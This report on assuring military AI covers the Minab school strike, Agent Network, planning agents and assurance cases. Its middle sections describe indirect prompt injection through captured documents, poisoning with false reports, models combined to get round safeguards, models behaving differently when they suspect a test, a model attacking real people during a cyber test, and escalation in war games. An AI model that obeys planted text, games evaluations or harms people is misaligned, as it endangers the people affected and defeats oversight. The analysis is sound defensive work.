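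The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times reported that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the one the strike's planners used, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised. Just Security wrote that a preliminary military inquiry reportedly blamed the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated target coding.

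AI's part in the strike is less certain:

| Claim | Basis | How well established |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target records wrongly listed the school as military | Several news organisations' accounts of the US inquiry | Well supported, though the Pentagon hasn't published its findings |
| Maven recommended the site for attack | Bloomberg's sources in the internal review, cited by EconoTimes | Plausible but officially unconfirmed |
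| Some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much | The same sources | Plausible but officially unconfirmed |
| Claude chose the school | General accounts of Claude's use on the first day | No direct evidence about this target |
| AI ordered or carried out the attack | None of Bloomberg's reported findings | Unsupported |

Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent records. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline goes further than the evidence in the article, which also describes old intelligence and staff cuts. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

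Other sources blame people. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military experts said it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. Without one, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

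*US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. If that is true, part of the failure was nearly the reverse of automation bias, because people dismissed a machine's correct warning. Automation bias could still have affected other people in the same headquarters.

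Most likely, the error began with an old record, and the software and its reviewers then repeated it. AI may have reduced the chances of catching it. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and some staff apparently thought it was doing a check it wasn't built to do. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, Erfan reports, and nobody with that job reviewed the site.

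Using poor data or trusting the wrong tool doesn't excuse the attackers. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the US military had to take all feasible precautions and clearly didn't. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Commercial satellite images showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls at the site as early as 2018, so checking recent images seems to have been feasible.

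*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for the hearing, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a better source on the wider risks than on what happened at Central Command.

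Three House members had proposed a remedy in July, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This might catch many errors that start in the software, but at Minab the outdated database was a non-AI source. The bill would do more good if it required the second source to be recent and independent of the first, such as a new photograph.

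### Measuring the supervisor

Testers can evaluate a human supervisor much as they would any other safeguard. DoD Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon's rules for operational testing of AI, calls for measures of the human-machine team that cover whether users can predict what the system will do, whether they notice when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they can react in time.

An instructor can test how well a pilot predicts an uncrewed aircraft's behaviour by pausing a simulated mission and asking what the aircraft will do next. A pilot who is often wrong will struggle to tell a fault from a clever manoeuvre. The National Academies committee likewise holds that people can't work effectively with AI unless they can accurately understand and predict its behaviour.

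To test whether people notice errors, testers have to plant some. Suppose they add 50 wrong recommendations and the reviewer catches 40. The catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 66% to 90%. If the system makes 50 mistakes a day, about 5 to 17 would get through. The planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones, or the reviewer will be more alert than in normal service. For a system that is wrong once in 1,000 times, planting 50 errors at that rate would take 50,000 recommendations. Testers could shorten dedicated testing by hiding planted errors in routine work over several months, as long as a second person stopped anyone from acting on them.

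Reaction times need care because averages hide the slow cases. Suppose a weapon fires ten seconds after it flags a target, and operators who notice a mistake press the abort button after seven seconds on average. That sounds safe, but if a quarter of them take longer than ten seconds, a quarter of the aborts come too late. If operators notice 80% of mistakes and stop 75% of those in time, they prevent only

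$$0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60$$

or 60% of them. A two-second delay on the radio link would lower this further.

The National Academies committee said that keeping on-the-loop supervisors aware of events during fast operations is a significant challenge that would take new breakthroughs to solve. Until those breakthroughs come, a supervisor who can't react in time shouldn't count as a safeguard in the risk calculation, however well trained.

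### Finding team failures during design

Measuring a finished team can reveal a problem after it has become expensive to fix. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose looking for such problems while a system is still on paper. They start from the idea that the person and the machine each go through their own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, perhaps at very different speeds. Their method has five steps:

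1. Draw what the person and the machine each do, in separate lanes.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of those points.
4. Rewrite the failures to suit the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For information passing from machine to person, they suggest asking whether people will use it as the designer intended, use it for something else, abuse it or ignore it. They also list questions about the machine's output. The examples here apply those questions to a targeting aid:

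| Property | What analysts ask | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | One recommendation in 20 is wrong |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most errors involve buildings that have changed use |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | A site is a target on one run but not the next |
| Stability | Does a small change in input cause a large change in output? | A slight shadow turns a bus into a tank |
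| Uncertainty | Does the system handle and report doubt? | A ten-year-old record counts as much as today's photo |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually at the edge of the operating envelope? | Errors soar when dust is slightly thicker than in the tests |

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary air traffic control system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. In their example, the controller can't understand a recommendation in the time available. After this happens several times, the controller may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it. Tracing backwards, they find two possible causes, which are that the data may be near the limit of what the system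 can handle, or that small changes may keep reshuffling the landing order. They suggest remedies such as a warning near that limit and monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance.

The question about intended use seems especially valuable after Minab. If analysts had asked Central Command staff what they expected Maven to check, and then asked Palantir what Maven actually checked, they might have discovered the mismatch over outdated records before the war. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and a large system has hundreds of such exchanges to examine.

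Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method but don't trial it, so nobody yet knows how many failures it would find that ordinary safety analysis would miss. The method also doesn't estimate how often each failure will happen. It probably works best as preparation for testing, when testers can use it to decide which errors to plant.

### Human control or human command?

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known standard for how much people should decide. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes more than a decade of research and advocacy on what happens when people lose such control over the use of force. The term still has no agreed definition. The UN group discussing autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

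The best argument for human control is that many terrible mistakes involve a single target. At Minab, the general instruction to attack military sites could have been lawful, and the error involved one building. Only someone who looked at that building, with current information and the power to stop the strike, could have corrected it. The law of war also requires people to judge particular attacks, which is hard to do from a general plan.

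*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this standard assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. It proposes building on mission command, which many Western armed forces already use with people. Commanders state the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risk they will accept, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The practice goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. In Australian doctrine, command includes responsibility and accountability, while control is the narrower task of ensuring that orders are carried out.

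The best argument against requiring human approval for each action is that one person can't direct every move of many machines, especially if the enemy jams the radio. Such a rule may just produce hundreds of hurried approvals that only appear to give control. Commanders could spend that time setting better limits on where the machines may go, what they may attack and when they must stop. Armies already hold commanders responsible for troops they can't always see.

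One weakness of the comparison with troops is that mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the commander's intent, and a learned system may have no such understanding. A lieutenant who finds children in a building marked as a barracks will usually realise that the general wouldn't want it attacked, even if the order didn't mention children. Hepworth and colleagues partly accept this weakness, rating machines "Yes and No" on several principles of mission command.

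The two ideas suit different situations. A clear intent and firm limits may be enough for an attack on warships in the open sea, where there are few ways to hit the wrong thing. If the target is a building in a town, someone should still check it using information newer than the target list.

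## Can language-model agents in headquarters be assured?

Testers can probably support narrow claims about a language-model agent, such as that it drafts supply plans from approved databases and has no means of sending orders. They can't yet support the claim that an agent is reliable throughout command and control, the work of understanding a situation, deciding and directing forces. Engineers designed most test methods for equipment that behaves the same way each time, but an agent picks its own sources and steps.

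### What Agent Network does

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its agents will scan intelligence and give commanders targeting options in seconds, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that they will also support operational planning and "predictive targeting". The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the US commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The project builds on work by Palantir, whose Maven Smart System supported targeting in the Iran campaign, and by Lumbra, a company led by military and intelligence veterans.

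The Pentagon says that Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". But an agent that narrows a hundred possible targets to three has made much of the choice before the commander sees the list.

The Department of War promised rigorous testing without saying what error rate would stop the project. The Pentagon's manual for operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, so it doesn't settle the question.

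### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the planning agent has to route a supply convoy. It looks up roads, checks bridge limits, requests drone images and compares fuel stocks, and each step uses the results of earlier ones. If every step goes right with probability $r$, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all $n$ steps go right is

$$r^n$$

If each step is 99% reliable, a tester who examines single steps will report 99% reliability, but the agent will complete 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time, and 50 steps only 61% of the time.

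Checking for errors and repairing them can change this a great deal. If a check catches a share $c$ of the errors and the agent repairs them, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 1% to $(1-c)$%.

| Steps | No checks | Checks that catch half the errors | Checks that catch 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

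The last column is hard to achieve if the checker shares the agent's blind spots. A second copy of the same model, reading the same outdated bridge record, will probably approve the same route. Richard and colleagues note that checks at the handoffs between agents can identify malformed or out-of-range content but not plausible errors. Such a check would catch a bridge limit listed as 6,000 tonnes, but not one listed as 60 tonnes when the bridge can hold only 40.

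Recovery also depends on whether a step is reversible. An agent can reread a map, but it can't take back a message that has already set a battalion moving. It makes sense to put the strictest checks just before irreversible steps.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. Many errors don't affect the result, and later steps sometimes expose earlier ones, as when a drone image shows that a bridge assumed to be standing is gone. Coding agents can manage long tasks partly because they can run the program and see whether it works, but a campaign plan can't be tested this way until forces carry it out.

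### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods are adequate for language-model agents. They reviewed 26 documents, mostly official American, British and NATO guidance, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice, they looked for the underlying assumptions about the system being tested. They also interviewed about a dozen people who work on testing, procurement, AI evaluation or military policy. They identified eight assumptions in four groups and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

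| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, and a sample can stand for each class | Put together actions that no class anticipated |
| Specifiability | They know which inputs will arrive | Choose its own sources |
| Specifiability | The list of connected systems is fixed | Gain tools and subagents after approval |
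| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from the same process | Let one early difference alter everything after it |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Change through what it remembers |
| Stability | The goal stays the same | Reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Parts behave in the whole as they did alone | Work from other agents' output, which no tester supplied |
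| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Act faster, and in more places, than one person can follow |

The paper illustrates specifiability with an agent that allocates forces across a theatre. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes, an hour before the main attack begins, reassigning the unit that screens it. Both count as "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples one case from that class might try the harmless move and never see the disastrous one. Finer classes would help, but somebody has to think of each distinction in advance.

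An agent that maintains a naval task group's shared picture of ships and aircraft accumulates assumptions that it didn't have when it was tested. When the watch changes, the incoming officer inherits the agent's observations and guesses with nothing to distinguish them. If the agent guessed on Monday that a contact was a fishing boat, the guess may be treated as fact by Wednesday. These changes don't trigger a new test because nobody has updated the software. Wiping the agent's memory every night would restore the tested condition but make the agent much less useful.

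Variation between runs also makes a planning agent less stable. Two staffs that give it the same problem may get different plans even if neither has made a mistake, so assessors can learn little about the agent from judging one plan.

To illustrate the problem of composability, Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent that delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the supply plan may assume a brigade is in the north on Tuesday while the strike plan assumes it is in the south. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the conflict. Human planners would probably have discovered it by talking to each other, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

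Experiments outside the military support the worry. In a 2024 study cited by Richard and colleagues, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt attacked two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time. By combining the models, they got unsafe output 43% of the time. They were trying to cause failures, so the figure doesn't predict what would happen in a headquarters, but it does show that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The effect of combining agents can also be hard to measure. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

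The force-allocation agent also illustrates the problem of supervisability. It proposes changes whenever a unit's status changes, so most proposals arrive during heavy fighting, when officers have the least time to read them. The approval rate is a poor measure of supervision because it rises both when the agent improves and when officers stop reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues prefer to count rejections and record the reasons for them. They did not assess whether any method can establish supervisability, which needs experiments with people.

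The study inferred the strain on test methods from descriptions of agents and did not test an agent, a limit stated in the paper. Classified programmes may also do better than the public documents suggest. Human staffs violate several of the same assumptions, since officers misremember, reorder priorities and write different plans for the same problem. Armies manage this because they have long experience of how officers go wrong, but they have very little such experience with agents.

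### Planted instructions and false reports

An enemy can influence an agent without breaking into its software, by planting text in material the agent retrieves. A language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, and it can confuse them. If a captured document contains a hidden instruction to treat a certain crossing as clear, the model may therefore follow it as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Checks on the format or range of an input won't stop it, because the planted sentence is valid text.

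Agents read so much that even rare tampering matters. Suppose an enemy has altered one document in 1,000, and the agent reads 200 documents for each plan. If it picks them more or less at random, the chance that it reads at least one altered document is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

Over 20 such plans, the chance rises to 98%. A competent enemy would do better by altering the sources the agent is most likely to consult, rather than random ones.

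An enemy could also mislead an agent with false facts, without any hidden instruction. If it planted one false report of a tank column and three agencies repeated it, the agent might count three confirmations. Human analysts make this mistake too, though experienced ones often know which agencies share a source. An agent can account for shared sources only if the records show where the information came from. Richard and colleagues recommend logging the source, time and route of everything an agent takes in. These logs help investigators trace a bad plan back to its origin, but they don't establish whether a report is true.

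Even after staff delete a false report, the agent's summary of it and any copies passed to subagents may survive. Current designs often fail to extend the correction to them. Testers can measure this in an exercise by feeding the agent a false report, withdrawing it a day later, and counting how many plans still rely on it.

The strongest protection is to limit what the agent can do. An agent hijacked by something it has read can't send an order if it has no access to the message system. But it can still recommend the wrong crossing to an officer who trusts it.

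### Language models in war games

War games are the best-known experiments on how language models handle military decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model gave in or withdrew. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

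GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended crises but much more aggressive in those with a deadline. A tester who ran only open-ended games would have underestimated its aggression, which is a good reason to include time pressure in an agent's operating envelope.

Earlier studies used models that are now obsolete. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) put one model at a time in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive.

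Defenders of headquarters agents can object that none of this evidence shows how a supervised tool behaves. The models in Payne's games played heads of state whom nobody could overrule, and their options included nuclear weapons. A planning agent drafts options for officers, who can reject them. A model may also escalate in a game because its training data include much fiction and strategic writing in which leaders escalate.

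This objection is convincing about the numbers, since the 95% is not an estimate of how often Agent Network would recommend a nuclear strike. It is less convincing about the tendency, because supervisors review the options the agent presents. If all three options on the screen involve attacking, an officer in a hurry is unlikely to think of a fourth. A more useful experiment would give the same crisis to some staffs with an agent and others without, and compare what the people decide.

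### When the model suspects a test

Every kind of test is less informative if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, and this is now a practical problem. The UK's AI Security Institute warned on 2 December that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

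There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they might be being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an added line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

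Anthropic's own audits also suggest that awareness of being tested can change a model's behavior, but they don't establish the size of the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether those choices became safer or less safe.

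In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Testers therefore can't assume that models always behave better in tests and simply add a safety margin. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent that misidentifies a test's purpose may therefore fail a test that it would pass in normal work.

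Mistaking a real operation for an exercise is more alarming for a headquarters than the reverse. During a UK cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software in their supply chain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Armed forces try to make exercises resemble operations, often with the same software and message formats, so an agent that has worked through many exercises could plausibly mistake a real operation for another exercise.

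Test awareness also weakens the evidence from failure-free trials. By the zero-failure rule, 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%. Suppose, as a worst case, that the agent recognises 96% of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only about 12 trials then show how it behaves in service, and 12 trials without a failure support only a failure rate below 22%. Running more trials of the same kind is an inefficient way to fix this.

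Testers could improve trials by making them harder for the agent to recognise. For instance, they could run the agent on a headquarters' real traffic for several weeks without letting anyone act on its output, then compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in tests. The public announcements do not show that Agent Network uses the models in these studies, so the Pentagon's testers would have to measure the difference in behaviour for the models it does use.

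### Claims that testers could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim about an agent's behaviour in command and control. They think testers could support four narrower ones, provided that the methods mature. Here is how the claims might look for the planning agent:

| Claim | Example | State of the methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded mission | It plans road supply for one brigade from six listed databases | Developers of self-driving cars already work this way; an enemy makes the conditions much harder to list |
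| Correct sequence of actions | It checked the bridge limit before it chose the route | Logs and simple rules are usable now; automatic judging is immature |
| Executable constraints | It can't message a combat unit without an officer's approval | Simple permission rules are usable now; formal guarantees for agents are still research |
| Measured variation | All 30 plans for one problem kept the reserve fuel intact | Repeated runs are usable now; nobody has settled how much variation is too much |

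The constraints are arguably the strongest of these, because an ordinary program can check each action before it happens, much as a run-time monitor checks a learned pilot's commands. They work only for rules a program can check, such as "don't message a combat unit without approval", and not for rules like "follow the commander's intent". Constraints on actions also don't prevent an agent from giving bad advice.

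Judging the whole sequence catches agents that reach an acceptable plan in an unacceptable way. Developers can use a rule to check the log and confirm that the bridge check came before the choice of route. For less clear-cut questions, they often use a second language model as the judge, and the results so far are poor. In the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. Verdicts also change when someone rewords the marking instructions without altering their meaning. In another experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judge's false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to explore and sort cases rather than to certify a system, which seems right, especially if an enemy can influence what the agent writes.

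Testers can easily repeat runs, but they have to interpret the results carefully. Thirty runs without a failure support a failure rate below one in ten, but only for that problem and that starting memory. An average over many problems can also hide where the failures occur. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may fail occasionally on every problem, or it may fail every time on one problem in ten. In the second case, a brigade facing such a problem would get a bad plan however many times it ran the agent.

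Some older engineering methods partly carry over to teams of agents. Engineers have long inserted faults into systems to see whether they spread, and testers could do the same at each handoff between agents. Combinatorial test designs are also well established, but nobody has confirmed that their assumption about how failures arise holds for teams of agents. Testing whole teams of agents by deliberately attacking them is newer, and there is no public standard for how to do it, even at the leading AI companies.

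Agent Network's announced uses, from planning to predictive targeting, cover far more than any claim in the table. The Pentagon could split the project into separate tasks and approve them one at a time, each with an expiry date. Fuel and transport calculations would be a good place to start, because a staff officer can check the answer in a few minutes and a mistake rarely kills anyone immediately. Target options would come much later, because checking one properly may take more time than the agent was meant to save.

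## What would a sound assurance case contain?

A sound assurance case would contain a claim narrow enough to test, evidence from the conditions the claim covers, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. It would also list what could prove the claim wrong, name the person who accepts the remaining risk, and give the date the evidence expires.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers start with a top claim and break it into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or a document can support each of them. Suppose the top claim is that a recogniser and its operator together approve no more than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets. Testers find that the recogniser wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. They also plant wrong flags in the operator's work and find that the operator approves 5% of them. The two results seem to prove the claim:

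$$0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

The multiplication assumes that the planted flags were as hard to judge as the real ones. If the testers planted white buses in bright sunlight, but the recogniser's real mistakes are dusty lorries carrying pipes, the operator might approve half of those mistakes. Together, the recogniser and operator would then approve one civilian vehicle in 100, ten times the limit. More trials of either kind would make the two figures more precise but would not reveal the problem.

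Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of a case. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) explains that *eliminative argumentation*, a way of building cases around defeaters, requires a statement of what each flaw is, where it applies and why it matters. In the example, the flaw is that the planted errors were too easy, it applies to the claim about the operator, and it matters because the real approval rate could be ten times higher.

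The Department of Defense advises teams to write down defeaters and answer them. It also warns that overall confidence in a case is hard to calculate. Small doubts compound, as an agent's small errors do. If ten independent steps are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 60%.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a case that covers a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

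1. Scoping. The team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. The component may have less to prove if a second sensor or an operator would catch some of its mistakes, but the team has to allow for automation bias.
2. Requirements. The team turns those requirements into something measurable. For example, "identify pedestrians at a crossing" might become "detect people with an accuracy of at least 93%". The requirements must also cover robustness, which means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.
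3. Data. The team specifies what data it needs and collects three separate sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they hide the data from the developers.
4. Learning. The developers build several models, test them, choose one, and record why they made each important decision.
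5. Verification. People independent of the developers check every safety requirement by testing, mathematical proof or both.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the real system, log its errors and test the whole system in realistic scenarios.

Each stage produces its own piece of the argument, and a problem at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system for cars and reports that it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for a single component, which detects pedestrians.

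Much of the effort in an assurance case goes into data. Hawkins and colleagues want it to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In their example, a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations. Teams usually can't cover every combination, so they have to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. As an example of poor balance, the guidance cites a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men. Training data for a recogniser would be similarly unbalanced if it consisted almost entirely of desert images.

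AMLAS doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. That limit comes from the wider safety process, so a team could follow every step correctly and still support a bad requirement. The method also focuses on supervised learning completed before deployment, so it suits the image recogniser well, the learned pilot partly and the planning agent poorly. Hawkins and colleagues include security only where it affects safety. Security nearly always affects safety in war, so a military team would need to consider enemy deception at every stage.

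Thales UK, a defence company, has adapted the method for naval electro-optic sensors, which are cameras and infrared detectors on ships. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a conference talk given in April, described requirements that become stricter as people move from approving each action to supervising, and then to even less involvement. The approach adds health monitoring and watchdogs, which are devices that detect when software has stopped responding. It uses STPA, the hazard analysis based on failures of control, to find malfunctions, and a method from the car industry to find hazards that arise when a working system is used somewhere unsuitable.

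Setting stricter requirements for more autonomous versions makes sense, but it could make the advisory version look safer than it is. If operators approve nearly everything the sensor flags, the software needs to be almost as good as it would need to be without them. The conference programme lists the parts of the approach but no results, so it shows that a naval supplier has adopted AMLAS but not that this has made ships safer.

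### What Britain's JSP 936 requires

Britain requires much of this work. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to object recognition, reinforcement learning and AI that supports decisions, so it covers all three example systems. It excludes ordinary search engines and low-risk office tools.

In the UK, each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the Ministry of Defence's most senior officials. Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer by October 2025, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers make sure that the right processes exist but don't test or certify systems, so the annual statement is not evidence that a particular recogniser works.

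Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who has to approve it:

| Rating | Who approves the use |
| --- | --- |
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, or exceptionally ministers |

The rating depends on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness because a team can lower the rating by listing an operator as a safeguard without measuring how many mistakes the operator catches. With a lower rating, someone less senior approves the system.

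Teams must analyse hazards, record where their data came from, and keep training, test and verification data separate. They must test across the whole operating envelope, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely outside it. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones.

The ministry's directive is firm about collecting evidence but only recommends showing that the testing was sufficient. Any safety risks that AI creates must go into the wider system's safety case. The directive sets no general error rate, and a team replacing a human task with AI may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one.

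The 2024 directive is Part 1. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, making a review due in November 2026. Part 2 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but *Supporting Resources*, from a military ethics project that worked with Dstl, lists it as unavailable to the general public. *The UK's AI Principles*, from the same project, gives teams questions about how a system might fail, who would be affected, and what harm not using it might cause.

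In 2026 the UK's Defence AI Centre published a handbook on applying the JSP 936 directive. *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, describes the handbook's templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and "system cards", which cover the whole system and its surroundings. The handbook's legal and ethical material was still unfinished. A June paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026).

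### American, NATO and European guidance

The US Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases but doesn't require them. The department suggests AMLAS for systems with learned components and tells teams to develop the case alongside the system. It claims that assurance cases help with 13 of the 15 testing challenges it identifies, which is generous because a case only organises evidence that somebody still has to collect. The department admits that cases take a lot of time and can become hard to manage. American testers therefore get more advice than British testers on how to build a case, but are less obliged to build one.

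NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in November 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, has an introductory handbook that teaches commanders how AI works, but it doesn't certify anything.

European rules mostly concern civilian uses. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes guidance from the European civil aviation regulator on machine learning that assists people. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) pointed out that European machinery rules and their standards did not provide for safety functions based on machine learning in factories. It proposed assurance cases so that engineers could justify the safeguards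 they chose for each machine instead of following a fixed list.

### A case for the image recogniser

Suppose a brigade wants to use the image recogniser in a desert for six months. An operator approves or rejects each vehicle it flags, and a targeting team must then confirm each approved vehicle with a second, recent source before anyone attacks it. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

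The case begins with the operating envelope:

| Condition | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Place | Open desert with little vegetation, inside a marked area |
| Weather and light | Daylight, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres |
| Camera | One model, no more than 3 kilometres from the vehicle |
| Enemy action | Six known types of camouflage netting, covering up to half the vehicle |
| Communications | At least ten video frames a second |
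| Task | At least 30 seconds for each flag and no more than 40 flags an hour |
| Software | Version 4.2 only |

The top claim is that, until 30 June, version 4.2 and a trained operator will together approve as targets no more than one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles they see in these conditions, and that the recogniser will flag at least nine in ten armoured vehicles. The claim needs both parts because a recogniser that never flagged anything would meet the civilian limit but find no armoured vehicles.

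Four sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data: the images represent the envelope | 40,000 images from three deserts in every season, with two people checking each label | Few images show enemy vehicles under netting |
| Model: it wrongly flags under 2% of civilian vehicles and finds at least 90% of armoured ones | In independent trials, it wrongly flagged 5 of 600 civilian vehicles and found 281 of 300 armoured ones | The vehicles stood at only 60 sites, so the trials were not fully independent |
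| Operator: approves under 5% of wrong flags | Operators approved 4 of 200 wrong flags that testers hid in routine work | Nobody was shooting at the operators |
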